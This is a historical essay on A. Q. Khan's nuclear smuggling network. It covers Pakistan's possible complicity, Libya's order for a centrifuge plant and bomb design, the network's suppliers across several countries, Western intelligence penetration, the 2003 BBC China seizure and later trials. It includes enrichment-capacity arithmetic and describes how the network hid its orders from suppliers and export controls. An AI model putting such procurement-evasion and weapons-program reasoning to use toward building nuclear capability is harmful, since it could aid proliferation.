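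The disagreement is partly about what counts as the Pakistani state. From 1988 to 1999, a president, a prime minister and an army chief shared power and often distrusted each other. Beg kept Benazir Bhutto out of KRL during her first term, saying that briefings there were on a "need to know basis". Khan could have had one leader's approval without another knowing.

Corera's view fits the evidence on North Korea best. Khan needed the state's missile trade, its planes and its military staff, and Musharraf at least had a warning. But no public document shows that a government or an army chief ordered Khan to send centrifuges.

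### Khan's removal in 2001

After its 1998 nuclear tests, Pakistan began to control its laboratories more closely. Soon after Musharraf took power, the National Accountability Bureau, an anti-corruption agency, compiled a dossier on Khan. The agency found that he owned several expensive houses and had $8 million in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. Investigators suspected that he demanded kickbacks from suppliers and skimmed money from unnecessarily large orders.

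In 2000 American officials raised their suspicions about North Korea with Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service reports that this led to an investigation, which found large deposits in the personal accounts of KRL scientists. Pakistan reportedly told the Americans that individuals were responsible.

Musharraf let Khan's contract as head of KRL expire in March 2001 and made him a presidential adviser, without putting him on trial or confronting him publicly. Musharraf later admitted that suspected proliferation had been a critical factor in the decision. Other officials cited corruption, and the Congressional Research Service says the United States had reportedly insisted on the change. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission lost his post at the same time, so Musharraf may also have wanted more control over both organizations.

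The removal, like FDO's decision to move Khan to other work in 1975, cut off his access but did not stop him from dealing with his contacts. By 2001 he had suppliers and workshops abroad that did not depend on his job at KRL, and his business with Libya continued. Pakistan says the transfers to North Korea ended that year, but Laufer writes that they may have continued until 2003.

American officials also gave inconsistent accounts of the threat. Shortly after Khan's removal, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage said that retired employees of Pakistan's nuclear agency could be spreading technology to countries such as North Korea. A few weeks later, another senior official said the cooperation had been limited to missiles.

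### What would settle the question

An independent interview with Khan might have helped, but Pakistan let the IAEA submit only written questions and relayed the answers itself. Khan died in 2021. He reportedly signed a 12-page confession, which Pakistan has not published, and in 2006 his daughter Dina said the family abroad had his written version of events. Because Khan contradicted himself so often, neither document would prove much without other supporting records.

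Officials' records from the time would be more useful. Cargo lists and flight approvals could show who knew that centrifuges were on board. Contracts and payment records for the missiles could show whether the army knew that part of the price was nuclear. It would also help to know what Musharraf ordered after he received the 1999 report. If he told investigators to stop the briefings and Khan hid them, the official account would be more believable. If he let them continue, the case that the state approved would be much stronger.

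Whether Khan deceived his government affects what could have stopped the sales. If he did, Pakistan could have prevented much of the trade by having outsiders vet him, audit KRL and inspect its cargo, and foreign governments would have done best to give Pakistan their evidence early. Clary writes that Western officials complained about Khan for years but never brought intelligence that Pakistan could act on. Pakistani officials tended to dismiss the complaints because the same governments had long tried to obstruct the nuclear program.

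If powerful officers protected Khan, new rules at KRL would have achieved little, because those officers could have waived them. Pakistan would have needed an inspection body that reported to more than one leader, and foreign governments would have had to put pressure on the officers as well as on Khan. Those governments would also have needed to share intelligence carefully, since a general who was protecting Khan could have passed it to him.

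If the sales were state policy, better security at KRL would only have helped Pakistan control who received its secrets. Other governments would have had to intercept shipments, penalize Pakistan or persuade the buyers to give up. Stricter controls on trade between states would not have been enough in any of these cases. The IISS dossier, as quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, finds that such controls had helped create a private market in nuclear technology.

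The United States chose to treat the problem as the work of individuals rather than the Pakistani state. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, and it waived its remaining nuclear sanctions on the country. When the allegations about North Korea became public in October 2002, Secretary of State Colin Powell said he was more concerned about what was "going on now" than about the past. In March 2003 the State Department told Congress that the facts about possible nuclear transfers did not warrant sanctions, although the government penalized KRL that month for its missile trade with North Korea.

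## 1997 to 2003: Libya's order for a complete weapons program

Khan's largest sale, to Libya, continued after he lost his post at KRL in March 2001. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had said in 1975 that his country would soon be able to "buy an atom bomb and all its component parts", according to Breivik and Toft. Iran had bought drawings and some parts, and North Korea had probably bought sample machines to copy, but Libya ordered an entire enrichment plant, uranium to feed it, a workshop to make more centrifuges and the plans for a bomb. Its order is the fullest test of whether a state can buy a covert program instead of building one.

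The evidence about Libya is also better than the evidence about Khan's other customers. Libya gave up its program in December 2003 and let inspectors into its sites, where they could check its statements against the equipment. Even so, Libya did not disclose its early dealings with Khan until members of the network described them to the IAEA in 2007.

### Two failed attempts at a deal

In January 1984 Khan met a senior Libyan official and offered to sell him centrifuge technology, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). The official declined because Libya had neither the people nor the industry to use it. If Libya dated the meeting correctly, Khan was looking for buyers three years before his deal with Iran, and probably before KRL had many P-1s to spare.

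The two sides talked again from 1989 to 1991 and reached an agreement. In January 1991 Libya received drawings and some P-1 parts but no complete machine, and its officials thought the information was worth less than they had paid. A UN embargo in 1992 stopped the rest of the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had seen this equipment and received some of it, which explains how Iran came to own parts that Libya had ordered. Tahir said Libya first approached Khan in 1997, so he may not have known about the earlier deal.

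### What Libya ordered and what arrived

Libya renewed contact in 1995. Tahir told the police that he and Khan met Libyan officials in Istanbul in 1997 and later in Casablanca and Dubai. The table combines the IAEA's findings with those of Albright and Hinderstein.

| Item | Ordered | Delivered by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | 20 assembled machines and parts for about 200 more | Began arriving in 1997 |
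| Sample P-2 centrifuges | 2 | Both arrived in September 2000, but one was unfit for use with uranium gas |
| P-2 centrifuges for the main plant | 5,000, later raised to 10,000 | Large numbers of parts from December 2002, but no rotating parts |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes, in 2000 and 2001 |
| Workshop 1001, for making centrifuge parts | One complete workshop | Most of the equipment |
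| Bomb design | Drawings and instructions | Nearly complete set, in late 2001 or early 2002 |

Each P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the main order came to about a million parts. Libya also received computer disks with complete drawings for both models and manuals for assembling and testing them, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004). But it could not build a P-2 from the parts it had, because they did not include rotors, which a centrifuge needs to separate isotopes.

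The finished plant would have been large. At the P-2's published output of about 5 SWU a year, and with 5,000 SWU needed for one weapon:

10,000 machines × 5 SWU per machine per year = 50,000 SWU per year

50,000 SWU per year ÷ 5,000 SWU per weapon = 10 weapons per year

This matches Albright and Hinderstein's estimate of roughly 10. The original order for 5,000 machines would have produced enough uranium for half as many weapons. The 220 P-1s were too few to matter, since at 2 SWU each a year they would have needed more than 11 years to enrich the uranium for one weapon.

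Daniel Geiges, who worked on the order in South Africa, described a much smaller plant. He told the BBC it could have made about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent a year, enough for one weapon. He may have meant only part of the plant, because Libya told the IAEA that its engineers, on a visit to another African country, had studied supporting equipment for all 10,000 machines.

### The uranium gas

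Libya could have used the uranium hexafluoride it received to test centrifuges, but not to make a bomb. The IAEA tested the three cylinders and found natural uranium in two of them, including the large one, and depleted uranium, which contains even less uranium-235, in the third. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), issued in August, gives the result for the large cylinder. Two tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride contain less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, under half of what Holdren's 25-kilogram weapon needs. Bonner and Smith's *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium* (2004) reported that Libya had received 1.87 tons of the gas in February 2001. It described the gas as partly enriched and cited experts who said it would be enough for one small bomb, but both statements seem to be wrong.

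On Holdren's assumptions, even the full order of 20 tonnes could have fueled only about two weapons, and the finished plant would have used it up in roughly three months.

Nobody has established where the gas came from. Tahir said Khan told him that a Pakistani aircraft had flown it from Pakistan to Libya. American intelligence traced it to North Korea, because plutonium on the outside of a cask matched samples from North Korea's main nuclear site. Critics at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere replied that the plutonium showed only where the cask had been. Libya denied buying the gas from North Korea, according to diplomats quoted by Business Recorder, but it had dealt with middlemen and may not have known the source.

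The IAEA compared impurities in the gas with older records and found no match. By 2008 it had traced the cylinders' route but not the origin of the gas. Tahir's account of the flight and the American evidence about the cask could both be right if North Korean gas passed through Pakistan.

### The bomb drawings

Libya's bomb documents reportedly reached inspectors in two white plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. Albright and Hinderstein write that they included 95 to 97 percent of the drawings for an implosion bomb and instructions for assembling it. The design appears to be that of a Chinese warhead tested on a missile in 1966. This supports the account in *Eating Grass* that China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb it had tested that year.

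The papers also contain dated notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The note-takers mocked the rival program led by Munir Khan, so they probably worked for A. Q. Khan. Libya named the network as its source, and the IAEA later traced the likely route of most of the information, though the papers themselves do not prove who sent them to Libya.

Libya said it had never worked on the design or even checked whether it was credible. The IAEA called this "surprising", given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. Inspectors then visited military institutes, factories and universities and found no sign of work on a weapon. In 2008 the agency concluded that Libya did not have the capabilities to design or make the components. Libya's statement is plausible, because a country with no one able to judge a bomb design might well put it aside until it had uranium. The warhead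 was also too large for Libya's Scud missiles, although it would have fitted North Korea's No Dong.

### The price

The Bush administration said the whole deal earned Khan $100 million, according to Breivik and Toft. Others have estimated that Libya paid $50 million to $100 million. The figures may not be comparable, because Libya's payments also had to cover the suppliers' costs and profits. Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the agency's 2008 report does not include a total.

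If $100 million was the full price, Libya agreed to pay at most $10,000 per P-2, and the total also covered the workshop and the bomb plans. That was less than the hundreds of millions of dollars Pakistan had spent on its own program, but the network had not yet shown that it could build the plant Libya was paying for.

### Who supplied the order

Khan had sent the early P-1s and the two sample P-2s from Pakistan. For the main order, the network decided to make the machines elsewhere. Breivik and Toft describe the Malaysian factory as a substitute for Kahuta after Khan lost his post there. A note on the machinery the factory needed dates from March 2001, the month of his removal, which fits their account. But even if he had stayed, 10,000 machines might have been too many to take from KRL unnoticed.

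The IAEA found that parts and equipment came from 13 countries. The main suppliers, as Inspector General of Police and Albright and Hinderstein describe them, were:

| Function | Person or company | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating orders and payments | Tahir | Dubai |
| Receiving and forwarding parts | Aryash Trading and other companies | Dubai |
| Casings and other parts that do not rotate | SCOPE, with Urs Tinner as consultant | Malaysia |
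| Valves, other components and machine tools | Friedrich Tinner and his son Marco | Switzerland |
| Plan and some equipment for Workshop 1001 | Peter Griffin | Dubai and France |
| Motors, power supplies and magnets | Several workshops | Turkey |
| Equipment to feed gas into the centrifuges and withdraw it | Tradefin, run by Johan Meyer | South Africa |

Much of the information about individuals comes from Tahir, who was in police custody and had reason to spread the blame. Griffin, a British businessman, denied any part in the exports to other countries and said his sales to Pakistan were legal. Investigators in Britain and the United Arab Emirates closed their inquiries without prosecuting him, and he won damages from a London newspaper over a report that Malaysia had found him guilty. Marco Tinner said his brother Urs had not known who would use the parts from Malaysia or for what purpose.

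Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) had about 30 permanent staff. Breivik and Toft valued its contract with Tahir for 25,000 components at $13 million, but the police gave the value as 13 million Malaysian ringgit, about $3.4 million at the exchange rate in Energy News Bulletin's *Scomi lands Shell offshore contract*. The dollar sign is probably a mistake, since the police had examined the company's records.

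Albright and Hinderstein credit SCOPE with 15 percent of the components bound for Libya. This figure makes more sense if it refers to kinds of component, since SCOPE made 14 of roughly 100 kinds. Counted individually, 25,000 parts would be only 2.5 percent of a million.

### Why many suppliers did not know, and why so many others could talk

Tahir told SCOPE that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner collected the drawings whenever the staff finished a component, and they accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets. SCOPE normally made parts for vehicles and other machinery, so its workers had little chance of recognizing a centrifuge component. Malaysian nuclear experts who later saw photographs of the parts could not be certain that they belonged to a centrifuge.

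The police concluded that SCOPE's management had not known either. American officials reportedly doubted this, and Breivik and Toft note that the owner of SCOPE's parent company was the prime minister's son. The police may have had reason to be lenient, but the experts' uncertainty makes it easier to believe that the factory was misled.

A supplier that did not know it was making centrifuge components could not report the order, but it also had no reason to hide its involvement. SCOPE packed its components in wooden boxes with its logo on them and kept delivery notes with addresses in Dubai. When Italian authorities seized five containers from the ship BBC China in October 2003, investigators used the boxes to trace the components directly to SCOPE's factory.

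Because the work was divided, someone also had to understand how the parts fitted together. Tahir knew suppliers in several countries, and most of them gathered only once, at his wedding in Dubai, which Khan paid for. When the police questioned him, Tahir named people in Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and Britain. Meyer admitted that he had known his equipment was for an enrichment plant, and his testimony led to further arrests in South Africa. Geiges admitted the same on television. The Tinners became informants for the CIA.

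Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2006 that the agency had linked 30 companies in 30 countries to the network. Many of their employees knew nothing that could expose it. But Libya's order had made Khan depend on managers and middlemen on several continents, any of whom could lead an investigator to the others.

Dividing the work also caused technical problems. Tradefin tried to make the P-2's rotors and failed, and SCOPE lacked the skill to make them. Ordinary machine shops could produce many of the simpler parts, but the network had not found a shop outside Pakistan that could make the rotors, the most demanding component.

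### Why Libya got almost nowhere

The unopened boxes that inspectors found in January 2004 are weak evidence of Libyan incompetence. The P-2 parts had been arriving for only about a year, and Libya had little reason to unpack them without rotors.

Libya received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges in 1997 but, by its own account, did not complete a successful test of one until October 2000. The IAEA's May 2004 report mentions only two successful high-speed tests, both in 2002. Libya thus took at least three years to successfully test a machine that someone else had built, while Pakistan had needed little more than two to get from drawings to a working machine.

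In late 2000 Libya began to install P-1s in cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. It had not completed any of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment to another site for security reasons. Secrecy therefore caused some of the delay, as the embargo had in the 1990s, but neither explains why the first test took so long.

A shortage of trained people explains Libya's failure to build a bomb. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) traces this shortage to the way Gaddafi ruled. In the 1970s he dismantled most state institutions, which helped him keep power but left nobody able to plan a complicated project or check its progress. Libya could not educate enough scientists and engineers, so it hired foreigners, including many Egyptians. Some Libyan scientists often missed work, and the government could not easily replace them.

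Money could not solve these problems. Braut-Hegghammer describes broken laboratory equipment that nobody could repair, and other equipment that staff left in its packaging for fear that the unstable power supply would damage it. Gaddafi knew no nuclear science, and his scientists told him only part of what was happening. According to a seminar summary by VCDNP, a research center in Vienna, Libyan officials believed they were only five years from a bomb.

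Her account covers three decades, and some of its examples predate Khan's main deliveries. Still, the official who refused Khan's offer in 1984 had given the same reason. By then, a European centrifuge expert was already working with Libyan technicians, but they still had no working machine when he left in 1992. The IAEA also recorded that the government body running the nuclear program changed repeatedly between 1986 and 2003. Libya blamed these changes for the loss of many of its documents.

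Through the network, Libyans took courses abroad in welding, quality control, computerized machining and handling gas, and seven or eight technicians went to Spain twice to learn to use a machine for Workshop 1001. But Libya told the IAEA that its staff had received no practical training in assembling or running centrifuges. Albright told Zawya (2004) that the Libyans had "real time" access to nuclear expertise. They could ask for advice when something went wrong, but that did not give them hands-on experience.

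Libya also could not make the uranium hexafluoride gas its centrifuge plant would need. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, mostly before it had any centrifuges, and on Holdren's assumptions this contained enough natural uranium for more than 200 weapons. But a chemical plant must turn the concentrate into hexafluoride before centrifuges can use it. In the 1980s Libya had bought a conversion plant from a Japanese company through an intermediary, but it came without instructions or the equipment for making hexafluoride. Libya would have had to keep buying the gas from the network or get the missing technology from someone else.

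The rotors posed a similar problem. Bonner and Smith reported that Libya had acquired a large stock of the special steel used to make them. Albright and Hinderstein think Workshop 1001 might have had to make any parts the network could not supply. If those included the rotors, Libya, the network's least experienced customer, would have had to make the hardest part of the centrifuge.

Albright and Hinderstein nevertheless thought Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if it had persisted and nobody had exposed the network. Braut-Hegghammer writes that the program "never even got close". Albright and Hinderstein's forecast depends on Khan's suppliers solving the rotor problem and continuing to help Libya's engineers. Without that help, there is little reason to think Libya could have run 10,000 P-2s, since it had not managed to complete a cascade of nine P-1s.

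## 2000 to 2004: how the network was penetrated and exposed

American and British intelligence had learned of Libya's order by 2000, before the network had made most of the equipment. Western officials had followed Khan's purchases for Pakistan since the 1970s, but it took them about 13 years after his first sale to Iran, in 1987, to see clearly that he had become an exporter.

They did have earlier clues. Collins and Frantz, in *Fallout* (2011), a book highly critical of the CIA, write that the agency had heard of Khan's dealings with Iran by 1988 but thought Iran was unlikely to develop a nuclear capability. Albright and Hinderstein date the first suspicions to the early 1990s. British intelligence also picked up occasional signs during the 1990s that Khan was discussing sales abroad, but realized only in early 2000 that they were all part of one business. James Lawler, a former CIA officer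 who helped lead the work against the network, said in an interview reported in The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network* that "we were very slow".

### Why the exports went unnoticed for so long

Khan's purchases for Pakistan hid his sales to others. Gordon Corera told the Carnegie Council that European authorities monitored the phones and order books of Khan's suppliers, and that one supplier knew they were watching every deal he made with Khan. But Khan was still buying for Pakistan from the same people, so an official who saw another suspicious order could easily have assumed it was for Pakistan too. Corera thinks the authorities should have noticed the difference, and he blames European services as well as the CIA.

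American analysts were also looking for other sellers. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005) reviewed the unclassified reports on the spread of weapons technology that the CIA regularly sent Congress from 1997. These reports repeatedly named Russia and China as Iran's nuclear suppliers. They described Pakistan as a buyer, first mentioned it as a possible new supplier in the report for the period ending in June 2000, and did not name Khan until 2004. Because they left Khan out for several years after the CIA had penetrated his network, they are a poor guide to what the agency secretly knew. They probably better reflect what most analysts believed in the late 1990s.

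Analysts also had a low opinion of the buyers. President George W. Bush's commission on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported in its Libya chapter, *Case Study* (2005), that before 1999 analysts generally saw the country as "an inept bungler". They thought it lacked both the industry and the scientists to build a bomb. They were largely right, but Libya could still pay for equipment, and few people seem to have asked who might be selling it.

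When evidence of Libya's purchases arrived in 1999 and 2000, the analysts overcorrected. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015, and in 2001 they moved the date up to 2007. The CIA did warn of "significant technical challenges", and the estimate assumed that Libya would get foreign help. But the commission found that analysts had often confused buying equipment with being able to use it. Most of their information was about purchases, and they knew much less about Libya's engineers.

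Lawler adds that the CIA had few people to spare for the problem during the Cold War, and that stopping the spread of weapons became a central priority only in the 1990s. In the 1980s the United States also had a political reason not to investigate too closely, because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

### Inside the network

In April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for the government, linked Khan to shipments of enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By September it had warned that the network was preparing to mass-produce centrifuge parts. In March 2002 it reported that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had set up production in Malaysia. By July it had concluded that his network was central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons program.

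The British and American governments still keep most of their methods secret. Lawler says the CIA assigned him in 1994 to infiltrate nuclear supply chains, and that he decided "I need to become a proliferator". The agency set up front companies abroad that posed as sellers of nuclear equipment and supplied goods it had sabotaged. He says no more than 10 people at headquarters worked only on this mission. In Britain, a team of experts spent years identifying the network's main members. The intelligence agencies agreed early on to share everything they had at working level, but they also needed some luck.

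The best-known sources inside the network were the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco. Friedrich had sold equipment to Khan since the 1970s. Urs moved to Dubai in late 1999 to oversee work on Libya's centrifuges and later advised the SCOPE factory in Malaysia, so he could tell the CIA what the network was making. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* reports that all three men admitted in a Swiss court in 2012 that they had knowingly helped Libya's nuclear weapons program. Marco had earlier denied this on Urs's behalf.

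Accounts differ on when the Tinners began working for the CIA. Space War's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs* relays a New York Times report that the agency recruited Urs in 2000 and that he eventually persuaded his father and brother to join him. Collins and Frantz, who used the family's files and detailed travel records, write that all three were spying by the end of 2002. Friedrich told the court that he alone had made the first contact, and his answers suggested he did so in 2003. He and his sons signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company on 18 June 2003.

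An earlier start is more likely. The contract may have put an existing arrangement in writing, and Collins and Frantz report that the CIA had already paid the family about $100,000 in the preceding months. Friedrich may also have been protecting the agency, since he refused to tell the court about its other payments. If Urs started in 2000, he could have been the source of some of the first warnings about Libya, whereas if the Tinners joined only in 2003, the services had penetrated the network without them.

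The judges doubted that the Tinners had contributed much. They thought the family had cooperated mainly for money and out of fear, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay them. But the judges had little evidence, because the Tinners would not give details and the United States provided no legal assistance. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, consider the Tinners' recruitment very productive.

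The brothers were jailed even though they had worked for the CIA. Urs spent 1,536 days in custody during the investigation and Marco spent 1,237, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring*. The article quotes Albright as calling it "ironic" that the informants served the longest. Their long detention may discourage other smugglers from becoming informants.

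### Natanz and North Korea

An opposition group, not an intelligence service, made Iran's enrichment plant public. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Iran had bought its first centrifuge drawings 15 years earlier, and since 1995 it had done much of its research at the Kalaye Electric Company, a front company in the suburbs of Tehran.

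IAEA inspectors first entered Natanz in February 2003. Iran had claimed the site was for studying desertification, Corera told the Carnegie Council, but the inspectors saw a cascade of centrifuges and a much larger hall with room for about 50,000 more. When inspector Olli Heinonen asked how Iran had done it, his escort said Iran had used information from the internet. Another inspector, Trevor Edwards, had worked at URENCO in the 1970s and recognized the centrifuge design, which pointed to Khan.

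In September 2003 the IAEA's board asked all countries to help it trace Iran's purchases. Albright and Hinderstein interpret this as a diplomatic way of addressing Pakistan, which therefore came under pressure before anyone seized a shipment to Libya.

The Congressional Research Service cites a Washington Post report that North Korea's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum, and extensive construction work, had alerted the United States to its uranium enrichment program. The CIA said it had no clear evidence of purchases for a centrifuge plant until mid-2002. That October, the American diplomat James Kelly confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. One of them reportedly admitted to the program, though North Korea has publicly denied it.

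| Program | What first revealed it | Year | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Suppliers who reported suspicious orders | 1975 | Less than a year |
| Khan's offer to Iraq | Inspectors who found papers after a defection | 1995 | 5 years after the offer |
| Iran | Opposition group | 2002 | 15 years |
| North Korea | Intelligence on purchases and construction | 2002 | 2 years, or 5 from its first reported order for P-1 parts |
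| Libya | In secret, intelligence from inside the network | 2000 | 5 years after it renewed contact with Khan |
| Libya | In public, its own disclosure | 2003 | 8 years after it renewed contact with Khan |

The figure for Pakistan makes the response look faster than it was, because Western governments did not understand what the orders were for until about 1978. The figure for Iran counts the time up to the public announcement, although intelligence services had suspected Khan's help much earlier. Routine IAEA inspections uncovered none of these programs. Inspectors mostly visit sites that governments have declared, so somebody else had to tell them where to look.

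### The BBC China and Libya's decision

Libya began talks about its weapons before it lost any of Khan's shipments. As the Iraq war started in March 2003, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air". *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) is the fullest account of what followed. It draws on interviews with nine former officials but relies heavily on the memoir of George Tenet, then director of the CIA.

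Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, asked their intelligence services to find out whether Libya was serious. For the next six months, Libyan negotiators made demands and would not agree to verification. In September Gaddafi told Stephen Kappes, a senior CIA officer, that he wanted to "clean the file". Gaddafi became agitated when Kappes's side suggested inspections, but said "visits" by experts might be acceptable.

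That autumn the services learned that the BBC China, a German-owned ship, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. With Germany's consent, they had it diverted to the Italian port of Taranto on 3 October. Authorities there removed five containers holding thousands of the parts, which the cargo papers listed as "used machine parts".

Four days later a British intelligence officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence. They replied that people who knew nothing about the talks had arranged the shipment, but they agreed to let in a team of American and British experts. During the team's first visit, from 19 to 29 October, the Libyans gave incomplete answers. In late November the negotiators presented more evidence, and on a second visit in December the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons program and to having Khan's bomb design. Blair telephoned Gaddafi on 18 December to ask for a clear public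 statement, and Libya renounced its weapons programs the next day.

*Case Study* calls the operations that led to the seizure "a critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programs to inspection. But SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that some observers saw the decision as part of Gaddafi's long effort to end his country's isolation. The seizure cannot explain why Libya approached the British more than six months earlier. Gaddafi had been trying to improve relations with the West since the late 1990s and wanted foreign investment, especially in the oil industry. His nuclear program had also made little progress.

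However, Libya was still receiving centrifuge parts while it negotiated, and it had not accepted any outside check on its promises. It let the experts in within about two weeks of the seizure. Without the seizure, Gaddafi might have tried to trade a vague promise for better relations and keep part of the program. So the seizure most likely hastened a change already under way and made Libya's disclosure much more complete.

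The war in Iraq may have added to the pressure. Robert Joseph, the White House official who helped negotiate Libya's final statement, sensed that Saddam Hussein's capture weighed on the Libyans. But American forces captured Saddam on 13 December, the day after the experts' second visit ended. Libya had already admitted to the program by then, so his capture could have affected only the public announcement.

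American officials also disagreed about how much the Proliferation Security Initiative, a 2003 agreement among states to cooperate in stopping weapons shipments, contributed to the seizure. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser at the time, later cited the seizure as proof that the initiative worked, while Tenet wrote that the initiative had "almost nothing to do" with it. Tobey thinks the services would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway, but that German and Italian membership in the initiative made it easier. Without intelligence about the cargo, neither country would have known which ship to stop.

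### Khan's confession

The seizure would warn Khan that someone had discovered his business, so the Americans went to Pakistan's president first. On 25 September 2003 Tenet met Pervez Musharraf in a New York hotel and told him that Khan was "betraying your country". Tenet showed him blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. Musharraf later said that earlier American warnings had been too vague to act on, but the blueprints were specific evidence. Tenet's accusation that Khan had stolen from Pakistan also gave Musharraf a charge that Pakistanis might accept against a national hero.

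Musharraf still took about four months to detain Khan. In *The A.Q. Khan Report by Pakistan ISI*, published by Fox News, Pakistan's intelligence service traces its investigation to press reports and to Iran's and Libya's agreements to give up their programs. But Musharraf had seen Tenet's evidence nearly three months before Libya's announcement, so a lack of information does not explain the whole delay. According to Albright and Hinderstein, Secretary of State Colin Powell called Musharraf in early 2004 and warned that the United States would "go public" within a few weeks. Pakistan detained Khan soon afterward.

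On 4 February Khan apologized on national television and said the sales had begun "at my behest". Musharraf gave him a conditional pardon and confined him to his house in Islamabad. Corera told the Carnegie Council that friends of Khan negotiated the deal, and that Khan had smuggled material out of the country that could show who else knew about his sales. That would explain the mild terms, and it fits the letter he had written to his wife as protection against the government. A trial would have let him accuse the generals in public.

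### Whether to keep watching or act

The British and American services watched the network for more than three years before they moved against it. Tenet defended the delay in his memoir, writing that agencies that act on the first evidence may "just pull off the top" of a network and let it grow back. The British also held off because they were still learning about the programs of Khan's customers. Early arrests could have exposed informants, and the United States needed a very strong case to turn Musharraf against Khan.

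The results partly support Tenet. Seizing a shipment in 2000 might have delayed Libya, but the services probably would not yet have had the blueprints Tenet showed Musharraf or enough evidence to overcome Libya's denials. They also had reason to catch as many members as possible at once, because any who escaped would try to cover their tracks. Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006) quotes text messages sent after Libya's disclosure between Gerhard Wisser and Johan Meyer, who had worked on Libya's order in South Africa. One read "They fed us to the dogs", and another "The bird must be destroyed", apparently meaning the equipment.

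Officials also had no obvious way to stop the network earlier. According to Corera, they considered blowing up plants in Malaysia but ruled it out. They also worried about how to stop businessmen in so many countries and how to convince other governments that the intelligence was reliable. The CIA tried to make waiting less dangerous by watching Khan closely. Collins and Frantz write that American and British intelligence also sent sabotaged equipment to Libya and Iran. It is unclear how much the sabotage delayed either country.

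Critics think the intelligence services should have acted well before 2000. Collins and Frantz argue that the CIA could have pressed Pakistan to stop Khan in 1988, years before Iran's second purchase. This is the strongest example of a missed chance. By 2000 it was too late to keep the technology from Iran, whose last known contact with the network was in 1999. But in 1988 the CIA apparently had no source inside the network, and the United States was unwilling to risk its relationship with Pakistan.

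The downside of waiting is clearer after 2000, because Libya received most of its deliveries, including the bomb design, while the services watched. By July 2002, when the British government feared that Khan might help his customers build warheads, Libya had probably had the design for several months. The JIC grew more worried about Libya's progress in January 2003, and the services acted that autumn. They may have had more time than they thought, since Libya was still far from building a bomb.

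The hardware did little lasting harm in Libya, because American and British teams took the centrifuge equipment out of the country in early 2004. The designs were more dangerous because anyone who had them could have made copies. Corera says members of the network began putting centrifuge designs on CDs in 2002, two years after the services penetrated it. Closing the network in 2000 might have prevented some of this copying.

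The CIA faced the same problem in June 2003, when a team entered Marco Tinner's apartment in the Swiss village of Jenins to check whether the family was telling the truth. The team copied his computer files, which included what looked like partial designs for a sophisticated warhead, and left the originals in the apartment as ordered. Collins and Frantz argue that the CIA should have confiscated every computer and document at once. It could probably have done so without alerting Khan, because the Tinners were already working for it and had agreed to the search. Even then, the agency could not have been sure that the family, or anyone else in the network, had no other copies.

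## 2004 to 2026: what outlived the network

No court ever tried Khan for his sales. After his confession in February 2004, he spent five years under house arrest in Islamabad. The Islamabad High Court ordered his release in February 2009, but the government kept controlling his movements. He died on 10 October 2021, aged 85, after catching COVID-19, and Pakistan gave him a state funeral. Breivik and Toft write that Pakistan questioned around twenty people connected to Khan and had prosecuted none by 2007.

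### The trials

Outside Pakistan, prosecutors in eight countries had by then charged about fifteen people with breaking export control laws. Breivik and Toft report that the sentences up to that point ran from fines to seven years in prison. The best-known cases, some of which ended later, were these:

| Country | Defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's from his student days who exported goods to Pakistan | One year in prison, eight months of it suspended, and a fine (2005) |
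| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser | 18 years, suspended, with three years of supervision at home (2007) |
| South Africa | Daniel Geiges | 13 years, suspended (2008) |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch, an engineer who worked on Libya's order | Five and a half years, after a confession (2008) |
| Switzerland | Urs Tinner | 50 months (2012) |
| Switzerland | Marco Tinner | 41 months (2012) |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner | 24 months, suspended (2012) |

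Neither of the South African sentences sent anyone to prison, though they look the harshest. Johan Meyer, who had made equipment for Libya at his factory, avoided trial by testifying. In Switzerland, the Tinner brothers had already spent about as long in custody as their sentences required, so neither returned to custody.

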